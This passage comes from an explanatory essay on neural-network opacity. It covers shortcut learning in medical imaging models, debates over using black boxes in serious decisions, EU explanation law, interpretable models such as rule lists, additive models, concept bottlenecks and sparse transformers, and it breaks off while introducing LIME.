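Maps of how much each part of an image contributed to the output sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the collections. To check, the researchers replaced the letter in one negative X-ray with the letter from a positive one, which raised the estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50 percent. Almost none of 1,000 random patches of the same size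 had as large an effect. In another image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners also raised the estimate, because patients were positioned differently in the two collections.

A simpler network and a logistic regression did no better at new hospitals, so a less complex model would not have solved the problem. Using the Spanish data did not solve it either, although the positive and negative images came from the same region. The negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, over different periods, so a network could still use many differences between the two sets.

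These networks probably harmed few patients. The Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, quotes DeGrave as saying that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", because doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests.

### Large pretrained models

The underspecification and X-ray experiments date from 2020. Developers now pretrain much larger networks on more varied data, but recent tests show that these networks still learn shortcuts.

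Some of the best evidence comes from pathology, where hospitals can take large models pretrained on microscope images of tissue and adapt them to tasks such as identifying a cancer. Medical centres stain and scan tissue differently, and the differences are visible in the images. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten such models and found that their activations predicted the medical centre more accurately than the type of cancer.

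A model could represent the centre without relying on it, but when classifiers built on these models got the cancer type wrong, the errors traced back to images of other cancer types from the same centre. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) criticised the 2025 study's main measure as unreliable for comparing models and replaced it with their own. Among 20 models, they found that those grouping tissue more by biology than by centre tended to lose less accuracy to shortcuts.

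General-purpose models that take both images and text have the same weakness. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on questions designed to expose misleading associations, and even the best models often relied on these associations. Further training on artificial examples helped even with kinds of association missing from those examples, but it lowered overall performance. *PragMatch* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chi and colleagues in which models answered questions about diagrams better than chance without the diagrams. The models could evidently infer some of the answers from the questions alone, which is partly a fault of the test. Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer such errors.

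### Whether more varied data would be enough

A natural objection is that this is a data problem and has little to do with opacity. A few hundred files from other districts on households in arrears would distinguish between the two rules without anyone looking inside the network.

Good evidence supports part of this. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checked four COVID-19 X-ray datasets for telltale differences in sharpness and contrast. It found them in the one that computer scientists assembled, but not in the three that medical professionals curated. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites Kömen and colleagues' comparison of 20 pathology models, in which robustness to differences between centres rose with the amount of training data (correlation 0.69).

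But none of those 20 models was fully robust, and their performance still dropped between centres after researchers corrected for differences in both the images and the activations. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* also warns that adding data does not necessarily reduce shortcut learning. The new data have to include cases where the coincidence behind the shortcut does not hold, so somebody usually has to suspect that coincidence first. The rent model's 20 input variables form 190 pairs, and the variables in any pair could coincide. Even if each variable had only two values, they would form more than a million combinations, far too many for 2,000 files to cover.

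Testing a model in a new place may not reveal a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at both familiar and new hospitals. If men were more likely to be infected in both places, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still score well at the new hospital.

The office can test a suspicion without understanding the network. It can change only the district code in a held-out file and see whether the estimate changes. It can also train the network 20 times with different seeds and look for households on which the copies disagree. Agreement would not prove that the copies are right, because they may all have learned the same shortcut, as with the ink marks. Averaging the copies may not fix the problem either, because some of them may have learned bad rules.

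Opacity therefore matters little when the office has 20 named variables to check, but much more when the input is an X-ray made up of thousands of pixels, with no variable for the style of the letter R. Somebody has to notice the letters before anyone can test their effect, and methods that show what the network responds to can help people notice them.

### Humanitarian work

Aid organisations often cannot get better data in time. For *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations*, Ali, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 specialists at environmental, humanitarian and development organisations between March and May 2025. They report that current AI seemed unsuitable for humanitarian monitoring and response because the work combines limited data, rapid change and political sensitivity. One humanitarian director feared that a system would miss vulnerable groups, and said the organisation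 generated huge volumes of data but could use very little of it because it was in so many formats and systems.

Opacity is a bigger problem when the subject is politically sensitive. The director warned that a false alarm in a land dispute could damage an organisation's reputation. An alarm is harder to defend if the organisation cannot explain it. Two interviewees from environmental organisations had similar concerns. One found it hard to justify generative AI's outputs to stakeholders, and the other declined to use AI-supported decisions when the model's outputs lacked an explanation.

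Only three of the 15 interviewees worked in humanitarian organisations. The study collected opinions and did not measure how often systems failed, so it is better evidence of why organisations hold back from AI than of how badly AI would perform. Conservation groups in the study were already using AI to classify wildlife photographs, a task for which species data are well organised and staff can check the results by eye.

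## What makes a network opaque, and when that matters

An aid organisation may be unable to explain an alarm because the supplier keeps the model secret, because nobody on the staff has the training to read it, or because the computation is too large and strange for anyone to follow. Jenna Burrell distinguished these three causes of opacity in 2016. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) consider only the third to be directly about algorithms and what people can know of them.

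Epic's first sepsis model was opaque to outsiders mainly because it was proprietary. It was a logistic regression, so a statistician with the list of weights could have seen what raised a patient's score, though a nurse might have needed the statistician's help. Publishing a model and training its users can deal with problems like these, but they do little when even experts cannot follow the computation.

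### Following a calculation and understanding it

Durán and Jongsma imagine someone halting a running program at an arbitrary point. No one could say how the program reached that state or what state it will reach next.

A clerk with a calculator could work through the rent model's arithmetic. One estimate takes 456 multiplications, or about 76 minutes at ten seconds each. After checking every step, the clerk still could not say why the household's risk came out at 11 percent, because an activation of 2.3 in the fifth hidden unit does not correspond to anything people have a word for. If a language model uses each of a trillion parameters once per token, a clerk doing one multiplication a second would need about 32,000 years to compute a single token.

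The rent model's hidden units are hard to understand because of how much each one combines, not because they have no names. Each unit in the first layer combines 20 variables, and each unit in the next layer combines 16 of those combinations. A nameless unit that combined only rent and income would be easy to understand as a measure of how financially stretched a household is. In *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) also attribute opacity to size, and say that it begins when a model has more parameters than human short-term memory can hold. If they are right, a decision tree with a million branches would be just as opaque as a neural network.

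Hatherley and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Anders Søgaard. A network has inference opacity when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, a given input leads to a given output. It has training opacity when they cannot say how the training data produced its parameters.

A model can have one kind of opacity without the other. In the two-variable model of the North district's files, anyone could read the weights on district and arrears. But the split between those weights depended on random starting values, so someone with only the files and the finished model could not have explained the split. The rent model has both kinds of opacity. Training opacity matters when people want to know where a rule came from. If the network gives a high risk to tenants who have had a long hospital stay, a caseworker would want to know that it learned this from only two past evictions.

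### Interpretability, explanation and faithfulness

Interpretability is the degree to which a person with full access to a model can understand how it turns inputs into outputs. An explanation is an account of a model's behaviour for a particular audience, covering either the whole model (global) or one output (local). Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Writers use "interpretability" and "explanation" inconsistently, sometimes as synonyms.

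It is hard to make an explanation both faithful and easy to understand. A printout of the clerk's 456 multiplications is faithful but doesn't help anyone understand the estimate. The explanation "high risk because of arrears" is easy to understand but may be false. Hatherley and colleagues quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the model. This argument is persuasive for global explanations but too strong for local ones. If a household's estimate falls from 30 to 2 percent when the office sets the household's arrears to zero, and hardly changes whatever values the other 19 variables take, then the short explanation about arrears is faithful for that household.

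The definitions also help with awkward cases. A tenant-screening company, for example, might score applicants with five lines of arithmetic and keep them secret. The score would be highly interpretable but still a black box to the applicants. Whether a system is opaque therefore depends on who is trying to understand it, and in this case the company could end the opacity by publishing its formula.

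When a developer publishes a model with a trillion parameters, the model is no longer secret, but its inference opacity remains. Publication still helps because outside researchers can then change the model's activations and test explanations of it, which they usually cannot do through a company's website.

A doctor may look at a patient and say he is about to get much worse, without being able to explain how she knows. She is opaque too, and in one respect more so than a network, since nobody can print out what her brain computed. If a colleague presses her for a reason, she may mention the patient's colour and believe it, although she had in fact noticed something else. But the colleague can question her, a medical board can hold her responsible, and her mistakes affect only her own patients, whereas a faulty model can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it. On the other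 hand, researchers can run one patient's file through a network a thousand times, changing a different value each time, which they could not reasonably ask a doctor to go through.

### The argument against black boxes in serious decisions

Many people think that nobody should use a black box to settle a serious decision, such as whether a family gets help or a patient gets surgery. Their reasoning is roughly this:

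1. Anyone who makes a serious decision about a person must be able to justify it to that person.
2. Justifying a decision means giving the reasons behind it.
3. If a model's output settles the decision, those reasons include the reasons behind the output.
4. With a black box, nobody can give the reasons behind the output.

Hatherley and colleagues describe the medical version of the opacity problem, in which a doctor who cannot understand a system's reasoning is not justified in accepting its recommendation. They also worry that the doctor cannot tell whether bias or a spurious pattern produced the output, and has no rational way to settle a disagreement with the system. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, think that better AI would make the problem worse, because doctors would have some professional obligation to follow systems more accurate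 and knowledgeable than themselves, even when they could not explain the recommendations to their patients.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that proven accuracy can be enough to justify using an opaque system. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have long prescribed lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that the drugs helped was enough to justify prescribing them. Relying on a plausible explanation, by contrast, has harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning, until clinical trials proved this false. London concluded that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, a general preference for simpler models over more accurate ones could lead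 to deaths.

An example from mathematics supports part of London's case. If a proof checker such as Lean accepted a proof written by a neural network, mathematicians could trust the proof without knowing how the network found it. The reasons for trusting an output can therefore differ from the reasons that produced it.

The comparison with drugs is weaker. A lithium tablet contains the same chemical in every hospital, while Epic's first sepsis model worked far better in some hospitals than in others. Drug trials also measure whether patients get better, while a held-out test measures only whether a model's outputs match old records. London saw this and asked for trials that measure patients' outcomes, and for each system to be used only for the exact task it was tested on. The rent model would fall far short of that standard, since its held-out test contains only about a dozen evictions.

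### Reliability without transparency

Durán (2025) defends a more general position called computational reliabilism. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, even if nobody can see how it works inside. The evidence for its reliability comes from how people specified, coded, used and maintained it.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations can make a network transparent. A second algorithm produces the heat map that is supposed to show why a network called a mole cancerous, and the doctor has no more insight into that algorithm than into the network. In their view, demanding transparency only moves the opacity from one algorithm to another.

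People can test an explanation without understanding the software that produced it. DeGrave and colleagues tested one by swapping the letters on chest X-rays, and a network's estimate jumped. If a good track record is enough to trust an algorithm, it should be enough to trust a method of explaining one. The X-ray networks also show how a judgement of reliability can go wrong, since their nearly perfect scores on held-out images would have looked like excellent evidence to anyone who did not test them at another hospital.

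Durán and Jongsma limit their claim to when belief is justified. They hold that to be justified in acting, a doctor needs reliable results and must also deliberate about what is desirable for the patient. Someone could therefore accept computational reliabilism and still think that the people affected by a decision are owed reasons.

When the office turns down a household, it can say, without looking inside the network, that it had money for 100 households and chose those with the highest estimated risk. It can also say that the network caught most of the evictions in its test. If a clerk had typed 0 months of arrears instead of 5, the household could not learn this from either statement. It would need to see its own 20 values and know that arrears affect the estimate. The household would also have a fair complaint if the district code kept its estimate low, but it could not discover this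 from any accuracy figure.

Accurate predictions also help little if people do not act on them. In an invented example, a network correctly predicts 45 of 60 evictions and a simple rule predicts 40, but caseworkers follow up on 70 percent of the network's correct warnings and 90 percent of the rule's, because they understand the rule. The office then reaches about 32 households with the network and 36 with the rule. Real caseworkers might instead trust the network too much.

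The argument against black boxes is therefore strongest when a decision is imposed on someone who may need to contest it, and when its results are slow to appear. Blackman reviewed the medical debate and reached the compatible conclusion that there is a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explanations.

### Explanations after the fact

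An office that uses a black-box model can use a second program to produce a post hoc explanation, such as a list of the variables that mattered most. Critics say these explanations give false comfort. Hatherley and colleagues cite one study in which such methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models, and another in which explanations with no real content raised people's reported trust about as much as genuine ones.

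Hatherley and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations can be useful even though they only approximate what a model does. In an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues, radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with a black-box AI alone. With the heat maps, they were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Xinru Wang and Ming Yin found that explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input.

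The evidence is mixed, since Hatherley and colleagues also cite experiments in which explanations made people defer more to the AI or made people and AI perform worse together. They suggest precautions, such as having doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's. They also point out that human experts give biased and unfaithful explanations, and see no reason to hold software to a higher standard.

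That comparison is less helpful to the person receiving an explanation, because an explanation can improve decisions on average and still mislead the individual who relies on it. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a manager who rejects a proposal for lack of money. The shortage is real and is a good justification, but his actual motive is fear for his own role, so finding the money would not change his decision. Similarly, suppose the office tells a household that its arrears are too low, when the district code decided the case. If the household falls further behind and applies again, the office will turn it down again.

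### What clinicians and public agencies report

People who work with these systems, or may soon have to, mention opacity as one problem among many. Giebel, Raszke and colleagues (2025), in *Problems and Barriers Related to the Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support*, held 15 interviews with 17 experts in Germany in the summer of 2023. Of 309 statements about problems, 33 percent concerned users, 19 percent data and 15 percent technology, where opacity was one of six topics. A representative of caregivers said that collaboration with a system does not work well if the user doesn't understand it. Only one interviewee represented physicians, and the number of remarks on a topic is a poor measure of its importance.

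For *Perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in Japan*, Kogetsu, Kato and Yamamoto (2026) ran focus groups in 2022 in which 37 health workers, including 20 doctors and nine nurses, discussed written scenarios. Opacity was one of 19 themes, and one participant argued that humans should be able to understand the reasoning behind an AI's decisions, but the limits of AI were a more prominent concern. If an AI detects lung cancer earlier than any other method can, nobody can confirm the finding until the disease becomes apparent. This is also a problem for London's argument, because the accuracy he relies on would take a long time to prove.

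*Systemic challenges in AI adoption in public social and health organizations* (Pulkkinen, Huttu and Suhonen, 2025) reports a survey of a Finnish government network on AI. Of the 930 members invited in late 2024, 82 replied, including 32 from the regional authorities that run social and health services. Respondents rated opacity at 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 3, close to the average of 2.05 for all 46 challenges. The availability of AI experts within organisations scored 2.4. With a response rate below 9 percent, such small differences are weak evidence about Finnish agencies in general.

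People who had helped introduce AI rated the challenges lower overall than those who had not. Experience may have reduced their concerns, or they may have been more optimistic or better funded from the start. None of the three studies measured whether explanations led to better decisions. Opinions are also weak evidence of the harm from opacity, since doctors won't worry about a hidden shortcut they have never noticed.

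### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The case arose after a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

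The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. It may be enough to say how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

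A plausible explanation that does not match the model would probably not satisfy the ruling, but the ruling does not ban black boxes. The city office could change one value in a household's file, run the network again and report how the result changed, without understanding the network. The right also applies only to automated decisions. In an earlier case, *SCHUFA* (2023), the court held that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An office whose caseworkers genuinely weigh the estimate against other evidence might fall outside the rule.

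The EU's AI Act covers more of these cases. Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 lets people demand an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output, if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include most credit scoring and judging eligibility for essential public assistance, so the rent model would probably count as high-risk if the office were in the EU.

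These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for listed uses such as credit scoring and public assistance, and the later one is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 13 applies from the same dates. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so it is doubtful that anyone can make much use of it before December 2027. Until then, a tenant turned down by an automated system would have to rely mainly on data protection law.

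## Models built to be understood

The city office could choose a model that its staff can understand instead of looking for explanations of an opaque network. Depending on the task, such a model requires anywhere from almost no extra computing power to a thousand times as much.

### Rule lists and point scores

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a person reads in order until one fits. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example that predicts whether someone in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest.

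An algorithm called CORELS, which Rudin developed with colleagues, found this list by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.005, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least half a percentage point. CORELS took less than a minute to find the best possible list for the Florida data.

The office would have to adjust this formula, because evictions are rare. In the simplified files from the North district, a rule that flags everyone three months in arrears catches 57 evictions but wrongly flags 143 other households. The rule therefore adds more errors than it removes, and the best list has no rules. If the office counts each missed eviction as ten errors, the rule becomes worthwhile.

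A point score is more flexible because it adds up evidence. Rudin's example has five items, including one point for at least two earlier arrests, one for being 18 to 24 at release, and minus one for being 40 or older. A total of 0 means a 26.9 percent risk of arrest within three years, 1 means 50 percent, and 2 means 73.1 percent. Each additional point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

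A judge can check such a score on paper, but finding a good one is difficult. With 20 input variables, each assigned a whole number of points from −10 to 10, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ possible scores. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a medical score by hand. For a moderate number of variables, specialised algorithms can now find the best or nearly the best score within minutes.

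### Additive models

A generalised additive model replaces the points with curves. For the rent model's 20 input variables, it would be

ln[p/(1 − p)] = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₂₀(x₂₀)

Each f is a curve that the training procedure fits to the data, and it can bend in any way. The total is the logarithm of the odds of eviction. Suppose b is −3.48, which on its own gives a 3 percent risk, and the curve for arrears has these values:

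| Months in arrears | Added to the total | Risk if the other curves add nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1.8% |
| 1 | +0.4 | 4.4% |
| 2 | +1.0 | 7.8% |
| 3 | +2.3 | 23.6% |
| 4 | +2.4 | 25.4% |

If a household is three months behind but its income lowers its score by 0.6, its risk is 14.5 percent. A caseworker can see exactly how much each variable contributed, and these contributions explain the prediction completely because the model computes nothing else.

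The jump in the curve between two and three months also needs explaining. Caruana (2022), a Microsoft researcher who works on these models, warns that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human behaviour or policy. Perhaps the city's landlords wait three months before going to court. If a new law made them wait four months, the office would know which part of the curve to distrust.

A purely additive model cannot represent combinations, such as a high rent that is dangerous only on a low income. Developers can add terms for pairs of variables, written fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), and plot each as a coloured map. The training procedure keeps only the most useful of the 190 pairs.

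### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

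A less accurate system that learned rules found that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have taken away the treatment that lowered their risk. The rent model would have the same problem if the office trained it on records of families the office had already helped.

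The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, but they did not know what else the networks had learned, so they used logistic regression instead.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with ten pairwise terms to records of 14,199 patients from the project. It had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. The earlier neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the additive model nearly matched them.

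The model learned the asthma pattern again, along with similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Doctors could remove a misleading term or redraw its curve. But removing the asthma term may not remove the whole effect, because wheezing, another of the 46 variables, could carry some of the same information.

The chest-pain pattern also shows a weakness of short rule lists, which are easy to read partly because they leave out most of what is in the data. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s rule system had no rule about chest pain, so nobody noticed the problem until they saw the additive model.

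A held-out test would not have caught this, because predicting that patients with asthma will survive improves a model's score on old records. Caruana considers the unrepaired model suitable for a health insurer, which wants to predict outcomes under normal care, but not for deciding who gets that care.

Caruana and colleagues also worked on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They trained on 195,901 patients with 3,956 variables each. The additive model matched the best black box, with an AUC of 0.78, but it had more than 4,000 terms. The researchers examined the six largest contributions for each of three patients instead of reading the whole model. At this scale, individual predictions are still easy to explain, but a harmful curve could go unnoticed among thousands of others.

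### Concept bottlenecks

None of these models works well on raw images, because a curve for the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a doctor. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues split the task between two networks. The first predicts scores for named concepts, such as "bone spurs", from the image. The second predicts the outcome using only those scores.

They tested the design on 36,369 knee X-ray records, with ten concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. The table shows the results of training both stages together.

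| Test | Ordinary network | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3 (root mean squared error) | 0.441 | 0.418 |
| Birds given the wrong species | 17.5% | 19.9% |
| Wrong species after backgrounds changed | 62.7% | 48.2% |

In the last experiment, each bird species appeared against one kind of background in training and a different kind in testing. The bottleneck model relied less on the background to identify species, because birds with the same wing colour appeared against many backgrounds.

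A doctor can also correct a concept and see the prediction change. In a simulation, replacing two of the ten knee concepts with the radiologists' ratings reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. But when training put too little weight on getting the concepts right, correcting them made the predictions slightly worse.

The main drawback is that someone has to choose the concepts and label them in every training example. Suppose the office wants a network that reads caseworkers' notes and first predicts ten concepts, such as "the landlord plans to sell". Labelling 2,000 files would take 20,000 judgements, or about 167 hours at 30 seconds each. Arthritis was also a favourable test, because radiologists use the same concepts to grade its severity, and no such official list of concepts exists for eviction.

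### Hidden information in the concept scores

A concept score can contain information about things other than the concept, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose the office's network scores "dispute with the landlord" at 0.2 for most tenants in the North district and 0.1 for most others. Both scores mean "probably not", but the second stage can use the difference as a signal of the district. A caseworker would see a list of sensible concepts while the old shortcut still affected the estimate.

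*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. The network had two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and its task was to tell odd digits from even ones. The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so neither concept was ever true. The second stage's accuracy should therefore have been 50 percent, but it reached 69 percent using the concept scores.

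The scores helped because they measure how close an image is to the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, for example, so the score carries information about which digit the image shows. The researchers trained the concept stage without any reference to odd and even numbers, so leakage can occur even when the two stages are trained separately.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task as

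I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the network's score for it, Y is the outcome, and I(A; B) is the amount of information that A gives about B. In words, the score reveals more about the outcome than the concept itself does.

Mahinpei and colleagues found that rounding every score to yes or no does not fully solve the problem, since even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about an image. Rounding can also reduce accuracy. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) reports losses of up to 5.11 percentage points on bird photographs. Some of that loss may come from discarding legitimate information about uncertainty, such as a score of 0.6 for a blurred wing.

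A low leakage score does not guarantee a readable model either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found almost no leakage in one, but only because that model bypasses its concepts and predicts the outcome directly from the image.

### Transformers with most weights set to zero

Nobody could list in advance all the concepts a language model needs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) let transformers form their own concepts but severely limited their connections. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, use a mechanism called attention to copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

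After each training step, the program kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero. It gradually kept fewer weights, until about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each unit had only a few connections, which made the network less likely to spread one concept over many units. In the rent model, the same method might produce a unit that combines only rent and income.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that could still do the task with all other units frozen at their average activations. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same loss.

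One task was to close quoted text with the matching single or double quotation mark. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit switches on at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, attention uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where its sign determines which closing mark the model produces.

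Another circuit determined whether a list needed one closing bracket or two. It measured how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause errors, and the model did fail on long lists. A correct prediction about new inputs is much better evidence for an explanation than a plausible diagram. Ordinary networks of similar ability failed in the same way.

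These successes are on a small scale. The team chose three circuits because they looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day of a researcher's time for each. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and the team had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the same limit.

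*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is much rarer in ordinary networks. Gao's team had some early success linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that changing a concept in the first changed the behaviour of the second. They do not expect sparse models to match the most capable systems.

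### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that people should use readable models for serious decisions based on tables of meaningful variables. People can see how a readable model reaches its predictions, so they don't have to rely on a separate explanation that may be wrong, as they do with a black box. She calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, and says she has not yet found a serious application that needed a black box.

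Rudin argues that limited data usually allow many different models to be almost equally accurate, and she calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. Having so many comparable models is also what makes training underspecified, but Rudin sees it as an opportunity because people can choose a model that makes sense to them. In the North district's files, "flag everyone in North" and "flag everyone three months in arrears" are equally accurate and equally simple, but a caseworker who can read both rules will know to keep the one about arrears.

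The set probably includes a simple model, but nothing guarantees it. Scarce data also make the set look larger than it is, because a test on 60 evictions cannot reliably detect a small advantage for the network. For the same reason, though, the office could not show that it had gained anything by using an opaque model.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. It uses more than 130 pieces of information and a secret formula. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports that CORELS rule lists correctly predicted whether people would reoffend in 66.5 percent of cases in the Florida data, compared with 66.0 percent for COMPAS. Short lists also reduce the chance of clerical mistakes. If clerks independently mistype 1 percent of entries, 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain an error,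 compared with 3 percent of forms with three.

The comparison is a strong argument against paying for a secret formula, but it is weak evidence about neural networks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin herself notes that it would be readable if the company published it. Reoffending may also be so hard to predict from such records that a complex model would do little better than a simple one. Readability did not make the predictions fair, because both methods wrongly predicted rearrest much more often for Black people than for white people.

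### Accuracy on tables of data

Recent comparisons with stronger competitors mostly support Rudin. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested six methods on 40 datasets. The explainable boosting machine, an additive model that builds its curves from many small decision trees, had the best average rank. On the 24 real-world datasets, its average AUC was 0.908, against 0.909 for LightGBM, a leading black-box method that combines many decision trees. Two more compact readable models trailed the leading methods by 0.006 to 0.014 on average over all 40 datasets.

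*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) also found that an explainable boosting machine with four well-chosen feature pairs ranked above XGBoost, another black box made of decision trees, on a collection of regression problems. But the readable model in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) did worse than XGBoost on 11 of 14 real-world datasets.

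The black-box models in these results are tree ensembles, but *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that such ensembles generally outperform deep neural networks on tabular data, and that additive models remain competitive, particularly on small datasets. Pretrained networks such as TabPFN are harder to beat, and the 40-dataset comparison did not include one. For a table with 20 named variables and 60 evictions, the office should still start with an additive model and adopt a network only if it performs clearly better.

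Rudin proposes a rule that would ban black boxes from certain serious decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. Her milder alternative would only require organisations to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The milder rule is easier to defend because regulators would not have to decide what counts as equal performance from a few dozen cases.

### Images, labour and misreading

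Rudin's case is weaker for images and language. For images, she points to networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training examples, such as the throat of a particular sparrow, and add up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the black-box networks they were adapted from. However, a person can see only that the network matched two throats, not which aspect of them it matched. For language, weight-sparse transformers need far too much compute to replace current models.

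Readable models can also take more work. Someone has to define meaningful variables or concepts, and many organisations have no one trained to do it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, found that those designed to be as compact as possible took much longer to train. Rudin argues that in serious decisions an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. She also found that readability can improve accuracy. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1 percent, while understanding the results and correcting the data improved it significantly.

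People can still misunderstand a model they can read. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the maps for pairs of variables are often so irregular that practitioners cannot interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts each map to a single smooth hill or dip, and its accuracy was comparable to that of standard additive models on six datasets. The tests measured accuracy and the number of components to inspect, but not how much better people understand the simpler maps.

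Caruana and colleagues warn against a more basic mistake, reading a curve as cause and effect. Suppose the estimated risk of eviction falls as tenants call the office more often, but only because frequent callers were better organised to begin with. A manager might conclude that calling protects people and start a campaign to encourage it. The campaign could fail to prevent any evictions, even though the curve accurately shows how the model calculates risk.

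## Scoring what each input contributed to an output

In an additive model, each variable adds a known amount to a household's estimate. A network doesn't provide these amounts, but a second program can score how much each input variable contributed to one output, either by running the network on altered inputs or by measuring how steeply the output changes as each input changes. These scores are called attributions. The main methods define "contributed" differently, so their scores can differ even when every program works correctly.

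### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a small linear model to the network's behaviour around a single case. For one household, the program works as follows:

1. It makes several thousand copies of the household's file and changes some values at random in each.
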